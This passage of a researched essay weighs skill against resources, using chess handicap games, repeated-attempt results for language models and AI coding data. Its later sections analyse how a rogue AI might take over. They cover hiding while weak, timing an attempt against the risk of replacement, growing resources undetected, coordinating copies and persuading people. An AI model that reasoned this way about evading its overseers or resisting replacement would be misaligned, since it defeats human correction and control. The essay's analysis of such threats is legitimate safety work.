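One strong player did beat Leela when the handicap was larger. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss.

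Xiong's win is weaker evidence than it looks. Ignoring draws, a player evenly matched with Leela would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five, and the prize went to the first person who came out ahead. Xiong also had a losing record on his first day, and said earlier practice against the version without a queen had helped. Both luck and repeated attempts may have contributed to his win. The scores of the other players, who were mostly far behind, are better evidence of how hard the challenge was.

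### What thinking time is worth

The two main results for a missing rook differ by nearly 600 points (2909 in blitz and 2321 in the long games). Kaufman says people usually play about 500 points better in long games than in blitz, so he suspects that a handicap makes time more valuable.

The reason is plausible, because a player with an extra rook will win if she avoids serious mistakes. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela. By the chain formula, if more time lowers a player's risk of a serious mistake from 1 to 0.2 per cent per move, her chance of getting through 70 moves without one rises from about 50 to 87 per cent. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points when players were given even the extra second per move, which adds 70 seconds to a three-minute allowance over 70 moves, though the players had also gained experience by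 then.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Most of the 600 points is the ordinary benefit of thinking for longer, and only about 100 would come from the handicap. When Leela played without a rook in Jerusalem, 12 of its 17 opponents were aged between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the field was 100 points stronger than its ratings, Leela's performance there was about 2421, and the gap shrinks to the usual 500 or so. Leela also moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the comparison measures how much people gain when only they have more time.

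The effect of time is still large enough to matter when interpreting the more spectacular results. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), an online debate with Kaufman, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman accepted that the engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that it was hard to persuade titled players to play them for small prizes and that cheating was harder to detect in them. He estimates that a fair match in long games requires a player rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. These estimates deserve more weight than the blitz results as a measure of how far skill can overcome material, because a human who loses a long game has had time to use what she knows.

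### Why a piece is worth more to a strong player

An extra piece helps a stronger player more than a weaker one. In remarks that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that a knight is worth around 1000 rating points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could start without a knight against an 1800 player and expect an even match, so at that level the knight was worth 600 points. An 1800 player could do the same against a 1400 player, a 1400 player against an 1100 player, and an 1100 player against a 900 player. For an average eight-year-old, he thought, an extra knight was worth only about 50 points.

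Kaufman's explanation is that weak players often lose pieces by accident. An extra knight is therefore a small advantage compared with their later mistakes. Suppose two equally skilled beginners each blunder away four pieces a game on average, at random. If one starts with an extra knight, she will still be ahead after all the blunders about 57 per cent of the time and behind about 29 per cent. Two strong players might each lose a piece this way only once in ten games. The one with the extra knight will then still be ahead about 91 per cent of the time and behind less than 1 per cent.

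Skill and material are therefore complements as well as substitutes. An extra piece can make up for weaker play, but a weaker player also gains less from having it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father, a strong player, even when his father started without a queen. As an adult, he knew enough to win nine games out of ten with the same advantage against a far stronger opponent.

Kaufman's ladder also suggests that Stockfish used its strength badly in titotal's games. If an 1800 player can give a knight to a 1400 player, who can give one to an 1100 player, then the 1800 player should be able to give the 1100 player roughly two knights. Stockfish, rated 3549, did no better than break even with titotal when it played without two bishops, a slightly larger handicap. Its roughly 1700 rating points above 1800 seem to have helped it little, although four games are too few to be sure.

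The results from Jerusalem give Kaufman's rule mixed support. He estimates that, in long games, Leela would break even with a player rated about 2600 if it lacked one knight, and with one rated about 2000 if it lacked two. So the second knight is worth about 600 points, which fits his older estimate for players at that level. But if a rook were worth more to better players, Leela should have performed worse against them. Instead, it performed at 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall. Kaufman attributes this to draws, because Leela allows early repetitions and weaker players are happier to accept them. But titled players drew five of their 17 games, and the others drew only three of their 14. Underrated young players could explain the difference better, though with so few games it may be due to chance.

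### Where chess misleads

In some ways, chess probably understates what skill can do. Both players see the whole board, so neither can hide their strength or build it up in secret. Neither can invent a better piece or persuade an opposing piece to switch sides. The side with fewer pieces must also start playing at once, whereas in most real conflicts it could wait, cooperate or avoid a fight until its position improved. titotal himself lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that help the more intelligent side outside chess.

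Hidden information can also hurt the more skilled side. Leela always has complete information about the position, while a general or an investor must act on reports that may be false or incomplete. Luck has a similar effect. If a coin toss decided one game in five, a player who would otherwise score 90 per cent would score 82 per cent.

Leela's model of its opponents was also unusually easy to build. Chess websites have records of an enormous number of human games, and a computer can play out any plan exactly as it would happen on a real board. Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games against people by December 2025, and a loss never prevented them from playing again. Someone planning a company takeover, for example, has few similar cases to learn from and may get only one attempt, so they could not find out as easily which traps work.

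The rules also stop the side with more material from using other advantages. A player who realises that an extra rook is not enough can't add another or ask for help, whereas a government or a large firm that is losing can often commit more money or people. Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine, because a player with an extra queen and a strong engine's advice would win easily. Outside a game, the side with more resources may be able to hire equally skilled advisers, and a third party may stop the contest.

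The result also depends on what the weaker player is trying to achieve. People found it fairly easy to draw in the queen-for-knight challenge, because Leela generally allowed a repetition when it was far behind, but draws did little to help them win the prize. In Jerusalem, Leela's opponents won only five of the 31 games it played without a rook but avoided losing 13, all of which would count as successes for a defender who needs only to prevent defeat.

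## How the balance changes for AI systems

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. Nobody can copy a skilled person, who takes decades to raise and train and can work on only one thing at a time. Money therefore buys attempts much more directly for AI. If one attempt at a problem costs $5 in computing, $500 buys 100 attempts that can all run at once. The same $500 could instead pay for one attempt at each of 100 different problems.

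A hundred copies of an AI system are less varied than a hundred people. They learned from the same data, so they tend to have the same weaknesses, and if one copy fails to solve a problem, the rest often will too. As with correlated bets, a hundred attempts then amount to fewer than a hundred independent chances.

### Advantages besides greater intelligence

In the same Noahpinion essay that quotes Chollet on the limits of intelligence, Noah Smith argued that AI could transform production even if individual intelligence has nearly peaked. His simplest reason is that firms can build more AI whenever they like. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a society can add mental work by investing part of its output in data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. Physical tasks also need robots, and he expects better batteries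 to help there. This argument about resources holds even if AI is no better than a competent employee. How much output would rise depends on how easily AI's mental work can replace whatever else is scarce.

Smith also thinks that AI could gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss fully knows how the company does it, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread across many employees, who don't always notice they are using them. Chinese refiners of rare earths built up similar tricks over four decades. Smith imagines an American refinery that records its workers with smart glasses and gloves and puts sensors throughout the plant. AI could then search the records for small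 improvements, and the refinery would try them out.

He says that this depends on handling a lot of data quickly and not on raw intelligence. But the refinery has to test the AI's suggestions in a real plant, and judgement still matters a great deal when suggestions are plentiful and tests are slow. Suppose the refinery can test one change a week, and 5 per cent of the suggestions would work. If it picks suggestions at random, it will find two or three improvements a year. If the AI can pick out a group of which 30 per cent work, the refinery will find about 16.

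Smith's last argument is that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers never managed to reduce conversation to simple rules, yet language models converse fluently, and Smith hopes that economies, plasmas or turbulent air will turn out to be predictable in a similar way. If so, some error looks irreducible today only because people can't make full use of the data they have. A machine that could make full use of it would be reasoning better than people do, so this argument conflicts with the premise that intelligence has nearly peaked. Smith accepts that Chollet would then be wrong. Language is also an unusually favourable example, because a machine can learn from an enormous amount of text but from far fewer recessions.

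### Buying success with more attempts

The best-known measurements of how much extra attempts can help a language model come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). A cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9 per cent of a set of real problems from software projects with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt.

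This is a large gain, but far less than the formula for repeated attempts would predict if every problem were equally hard. With a 15.9 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, the model would have solved 58 per cent in five attempts and practically all of them in 250. It actually solved about 30 per cent in five. It could solve some problems easily and others hardly ever, and extra attempts helped mostly with those in between. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

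Within a family of models, a better model was worth a roughly constant multiple of attempts. If a small model needed ten times as many attempts as a large one to solve 20 per cent of a set of problems, it would also need about ten times as many to solve 40 per cent. The choice between them then depends on what an attempt costs. Brown and colleagues compared prices on the software problems:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Solved | Total cost |
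|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The weaker model won here because each attempt cost less than a tenth as much. Given the same amount of computing, a small Llama model also solved more mathematics problems than one almost nine times its size. On competitive programming, however, the larger model nearly always solved more problems for the same computing.

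### Picking out the right answer

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, even if nobody could tell which one. With software, automated tests can check each attempt. On mathematics problems without such a check, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when Brown and colleagues chose a single answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, a hundred times as much computing raised the best result only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

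Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 3 attempts in 100 give the right answer and 30 make the same mistake, then 10,000 attempts will produce about 300 right answers and 3,000 copies of the mistake. Extra attempts only make the mistake more certain to win the vote.

Software tests have faults too. In 11.3 per cent of the software problems, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same solution. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one correct solution. Faults that let wrong solutions pass matter more as the number of attempts grows. If each wrong solution has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 will pass is about 87 per cent.

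### Does training add abilities or save attempts?

Developers can also use computing power for more training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. This might teach the model to solve new problems, or only help it solve the same problems in fewer attempts.

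Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the working behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems in a school-level set and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They concluded that this kind of training reduces the number of attempts a model needs without adding abilities, whereas *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can add them.

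*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can gain new abilities and still do worse with many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 12.5 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. The model's average success with one attempt rises from about 7 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, it was already practically certain to solve the first problem, and its chance of solving the second falls from 92 to 23 per cent. Losses like this can outweigh the gains from newly solvable problems in the model's average success.

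Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small mathematics model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, its success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its success rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they then trained it only on problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts, its success rate with 256 attempts on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

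If every practice attempt fails, the training usually has no success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by first showing models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. Averaged over five models, success with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary training. The worked solutions came from a teacher model, so the result also supports what Yue and colleagues said about distillation.

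The evidence for models that use tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and 100 questions that required two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. A model allowed only one search can't answer such a question properly, however often it tries. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five searches per attempt, the model solved 77 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. If training made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time.

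Together, the replies show that reinforcement learning can increase the range of problems a model can solve, but that the standard method mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading systems may behave differently.

### Skill and attempts on unsolved problems

A test from September 2026 shows more clearly how skill and attempts work together. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

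A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
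| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra didn't need repeated attempts for the first two conjectures. It failed at least half the time on the next three, so it could easily have missed them with a single attempt at each. It solved none of the other 56 in a total of 172 attempts. If its average chance of success on these had been above about 1.7 per cent per attempt, it would probably have solved at least one. A few may still be within its reach, since a model with a one in three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

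The other four models got no extra attempts, and one failed attempt doesn't show whether more would have helped. Suppose one of these models had a 5 per cent chance of solving No. 74 on each attempt. It would need 45 attempts for a 90 per cent chance, at a cost of up to $13,500, while Astra's solutions to that problem cost $159 on average. If the weaker model had no chance at all, no budget would be enough.

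Extra solutions also became more expensive. The fixed-budget run would have cost about $20,000 at the intended limits, or $10,000 per solution, whereas all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Each of the three further solutions therefore cost at least $60,000 on average. The researchers also varied the budget and the set-up, so these figures don't measure the effect of repetition alone. Even in the first run, Astra spent more than intended, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the researchers used those of an older model. Astra's failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. The researchers corrected the score by leaving out a solution to No. 1 that had cost $405.

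Lean made it practical to run so many attempts, because a program could reject the failures without a mathematician reading them. In another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees had to review 39 AI submissions written in ordinary mathematical language. But writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. So in some of its failed attempts, Astra may have found a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean.

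According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark page (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's five were clearly not the limit for AI. But a list of solutions can't show how much came from skill and how much from repeated attempts unless the developer also reports the failures and the cost.

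### From writing code to useful software

Tests can check whether code runs, but not whether anyone wants it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved changes to their code 40 per cent more often after adopting AI tools that complete lines of code. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

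Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, lower than any value that Kording and Marinescu tried for the whole economy. If we assume that the two kinds of effort have equal weight, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by 24 per cent, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. Multiplying AI effort by 2.8 and doubling human effort would raise output by 127 per cent. With an elasticity this low, more AI soon adds very little unless people do more too.

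Earlier data also suggest that AI often replaces work instead of adding to it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' output, measured by online contributions, by only 3.6 per cent. If all the AI code had been additional, the number of functions would have risen by about 41 per cent. Programmers may have spent the time they saved on work that doesn't appear in these records, or on rest.

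Review is one of the human tasks that limit output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes one company's "2x mandate" for AI-assisted programming. AI came to write about 90 per cent of *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI systems reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. By these figures, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

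The company therefore kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers, who did not become faster. Pull requests written by AI were larger and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to acceptance. The company accepted them as often as other pull requests, but this doesn't show that they were equally good, because an overloaded reviewer may approve code more readily.

Studies differ on what the extra review consists of. At this company, reviewers made about 9 per cent more comments on AI code without asking for more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds.

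Faster review would help a company release the code it has written, but it would not create more users, and people have limited time for apps. At that point, a better idea of what people need might help a developer more than another thousand lines of code.

### Agents that handle money

Profit is an imperfect test of an AI agent's ability to succeed, because it also depends on starting capital and luck. An agent that turns $1 million into $1.1 million makes more money than one that turns $1,000 into $2,000, but the second earns a far higher percentage return. Comparing percentage returns removes only part of the advantage of starting with more money, because larger reserves also help an agent survive early losses.

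Luck is harder to remove. Suppose an agent stakes 10 per cent of its current money on each of 200 even-money bets. If it has no skill, it will still make a profit about 22 per cent of the time. If it has a 55 per cent chance of winning each bet, it will lose money about 26 per cent of the time. A single trading record of this length is therefore weak evidence of an agent's skill.

Copying makes it easier in one way and harder in another to tell skill from luck. A developer can run the same agent many times from the same starting balance, which nobody can do with a shopkeeper. But the developer can also publish only the best run. If 1,000 copies with no skill each started with £100 and made those 200 bets independently, the luckiest would probably end with more than £3,000.

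Repeated runs also need different conditions. In the betting test by Grady and colleagues, every AI system lost money on average, but all 25 runs covered the same football season. Surprising match results that season could have hurt every system. More runs on the same season would show how much the systems' choices vary, but testing them on other seasons would provide better evidence of skill.

### What a larger training budget buys

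In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the richest AI developers' lead will eventually shrink. That lead might be expected to keep growing if computing power buys both better models and more attempts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy covers the paper in a research brief, *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026). The paper compares a developer whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold every year with one who always spends $1,000.

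The second developer's models still improve, because chips get cheaper and training methods get better for everyone. The researchers measure performance by *loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the right answer. Each cut in loss takes a larger increase in computing than the one before.

In a simple version, suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years and better methods double its effect every eight months. Each year, a fixed budget then buys four times as much effective computing as the year before, and the growing budget buys 14.4 times as much. Suppose also that halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundredfold increase in computing, and that this part starts at 1 for both developers.

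| Years | Growing budget | Fixed budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.812 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.536 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

The gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer's spending reaches about $366 million a year by the tenth year. The main assumption is that both developers train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better methods. If the richer one keeps its methods secret, or uses its models to produce better training data, the poorer one may not catch up. The researchers are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from synthetic data or choose their own training data.

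Researchers found signs of convergence among commercial models with fixed running costs, though the data are sparse and a test's maximum score can hide differences between models.

The richer developer's advantage may not shrink even when the gap in loss does. In the tenth year of the example, its model has about a seventh of the avoidable loss of the poorer developer's model. If it also made about a seventh as many mistakes in long tasks, it could complete tasks about seven times as long, compared with less than twice as long in the third year. The researchers accept that small differences can also have large effects in competitive settings, at least until both sides play almost perfectly. The poorer developer's model might then be good enough for most everyday work but still lose most contests against the richer developer's model.

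## Whether a highly capable AI could overcome a lack of resources

In that comparison, people own both models and decide what to do with them. Some researchers worry about an AI system that pursues goals nobody gave it and starts with almost nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. The AI starts with far fewer resources than humanity.
2. It reasons much better than people do.
3. It can turn better reasoning into resources faster than people respond.

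If all three premises stay true for long enough, the AI ends up with more resources than everyone else. Few people would dispute that an AI acting alone starts with few resources. The premise of much better reasoning is an assumption about future systems, since the best forecasting systems of 2026 only roughly matched trained people. The argument therefore depends most on the premise about speed, because even an AI that reasons very well has to obtain money, computers or people's help before anyone stops it.

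*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and by many paths. If an AI had ten independent paths, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, its chance of succeeding by at least one would be 89 per cent. But if all ten depended on the same stolen computers, anyone who found those computers would block every path.

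### Does power come from reasoning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in May 2026 that intelligence mostly doesn't bring power. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of areas. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had defined power instead. He wrote that skill with abstract ideas is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but that the people with the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

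Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decisive. Outside games, power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Trump can give orders because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Training an AI to write better code doesn't give it that authority or trust. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and could have whatever skills and drives a politician has. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

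Patel is right that reasoning doesn't give someone authority by itself, as the engineers with a good plan for a city's water system discovered. His evidence from powerful people is weaker, because he looks only at people who succeeded. One of his readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* treats charm as largely a kind of social intelligence. If so, an AI with good enough social reasoning could win some of the trust that Patel thinks it would lack.

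His prediction about firms is also less reassuring than it sounds. A firm that automates its work gives AI systems resources from the start, including budgets, accounts and permission to deal with suppliers. Another reader suggested that a firm might be one of the easiest places for a very capable AI to gain power unchecked.

### Many copies with the same goals

People need one another partly because their abilities differ. A physicist may understand what a new technology makes possible but be unable to lead a government, and a politician may have the opposite problem. A reply to the crosspost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a single AI could have both kinds of skill, and that thousands of copies could then pursue the same goals together, because they would already be a large organisation whose members trust one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation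 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face. This suggests that the number of agents can matter as well as their individual skill.

Copies of an AI can replace employees and advisers, but not the people who own the computers they run on. To run more copies, the AI must first obtain more computing power. The copies also may not share goals. If one is negotiating for a buyer and another for a seller, each may just pursue its assigned task.

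Having more copies also makes secrecy harder. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of attracting attention in a given month. One copy would probably go unnoticed for decades. With a thousand copies acting independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one attracts attention in the first month.

### Discovered early, or waiting

titotal drew a hopeful conclusion from his handicap games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and argued that working out the details of such a fight is pointless because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face the world's combined armed forces while still relying on people for electricity and servers. He found it hard to see how the AI could outthink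 a missile on its way to its data centre. He also suggested that people might defeat a much more intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they could control.

Titotal's readers objected that a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. Whether people spot the deception depends on how well they reason compared with the AI. Humanity's resources don't help until people know there is a threat, much as titotal's extra rook did little for him while it stayed in the corner. The objection weakens his argument considerably, because the argument only covers an AI that people have already found.

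But waiting is risky for the AI. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 50 per cent chance if it waits a year, but there is a 30 per cent chance that its developer will replace it or discover its plans in the meantime. Waiting gives it a 35 per cent chance of success (0.7 × 50), so it should wait. If the chance of replacement or discovery were 70 per cent, waiting would give it only a 15 per cent chance of success, and it would do better to act while it was still weak. Developers often replace a model within months, which favours acting early, unless the AI expects its successor to have the same goals.

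An AI may also do better never to try to take complete control. In Patel's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that where power is spread among many actors, an AI would have to weigh what it could gain, its chance of success and how good its alternative was. If it valued complete control at 100, continued cooperation with people at 60 and a failed attempt at zero, it would need more than a 60 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If it valued cooperation at only 10, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough.

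### How long growth takes

An AI that waits may be gathering resources, and a simple model shows how much a poor start would hold it back. Suppose its resources grow in proportion to what it already has, as an investor's money does when she reinvests her profits. If it starts with *R*₀ and grows at a rate *g*, then after *t* years it has *R* = *R*₀*e*ᵍᵗ. Solving for the time gives

*t* = ln(*R*/*R*₀) / *g*.

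For resources that grow tenfold every year, *g* is ln 10, or about 2.3. For resources that double every year, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Starting money | Years to reach $10 billion at tenfold growth | Years at doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6 | 20 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 17 |
| $10 million | 3 | 10 |

An AI that starts with $10,000 and multiplies its money tenfold each year would reach $10 billion in six years. Starting ten times richer would save only one year. Doubling its exponential growth rate *g*, so that its money grows a hundredfold each year, would save three years, as much as starting a thousand times richer. If nothing disturbs its growth, a small start therefore delays the AI little, and reasoning that raises the growth rate helps far more than initial wealth.

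Even $10 billion would be far too little to control the world, whose economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. Reaching $100 trillion would take another four years if the money grew tenfold each year, or about 13 if it doubled each year. Six years of tenfold growth would be extraordinary for any organisation. The model's results depend on the assumption that an AI could grow that fast, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

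### What disturbs the growth

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that people discover the AI and shut it down. Its chance of getting through six years is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If its resources only double each year, it needs 20 years, and its chance falls below 0.1 per cent. In general, its chance of reaching *R* undiscovered is

(*R*₀/*R*)ʰᐟᵍ,

where *h* is the rate of discovery (about 0.36 for a 30 per cent chance per year). Starting resources now matter more than they did in the undisturbed model. Starting with $100,000 instead of $10,000 still saves one year at tenfold growth, but that year raises the chance of success from 12 to 17 per cent.

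An AI could try to hide by growing more slowly. If doubling each year carried only a 5 per cent annual risk of discovery, it would have a 36 per cent chance of getting through the 20 years, three times its chance with the faster plan. But slow growth gives everyone else 20 years to build better AI and better defences. The 36 per cent figure also depends on discovery being equally likely at every size. A $1 billion operation is probably easier to notice than a $10,000 one, although it may also be harder to shut down.

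Rivals' resources also grow, so the AI can overtake them only if its own grow faster, and the time this takes depends on the difference between the growth rates. If the AI starts with a millionth of its rivals' resources and grows tenfold a year while theirs double, it catches up after about 8.6 years. If theirs grow fivefold a year, it needs about 20 years. If its rivals use equally capable AI and grow at the same rate, it never catches up.

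The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly some rivals catch up. It found that recent *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well in cyber tests as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If an AI could increase its resources tenfold a year, but only until someone else had a system as good, a lead of four to seven months would let it multiply them by two to four. This estimate is rough because the tests covered only cyber skills and because an AI that kept improving could stay ahead. But improving usually requires a great deal of computing power for training, which an AI with few resources would not have.

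Growth also slows when an agent runs out of opportunities to use its skill. Suppose an AI earns money from small programming jobs, and all the jobs it can get are worth $10 million a year. It could turn $10,000 into $10 million in three years. After that, it could add at most $10 million a year, so reaching $10 billion would take about another thousand years rather than three. To avoid this limit, it would have to find other kinds of work or sources of money, each of which might have its own limit and risk of discovery.

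### Persuading people

Persuasion could get round many of these obstacles, since a person who trusts an AI may give it money, information or access. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and expert human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

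| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

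The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The AI's persuasiveness therefore did not come from more accurate beliefs, and it may not have come from better reasoning either.

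The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed lasting support might have to keep talking to the same people, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

An AI would also have to reach people before it could persuade them. One of Patel's readers imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually. That candidate would have a large advantage, but voters would first have to agree to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online platforms can keep an AI out by checking identities, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying people to take part. They also note that their participants were talking to strangers.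 A friend or an experienced negotiator might be more persuasive than the people they tested. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also much easier than persuading an official to hand over a password, which could get her fired.

### Earning money

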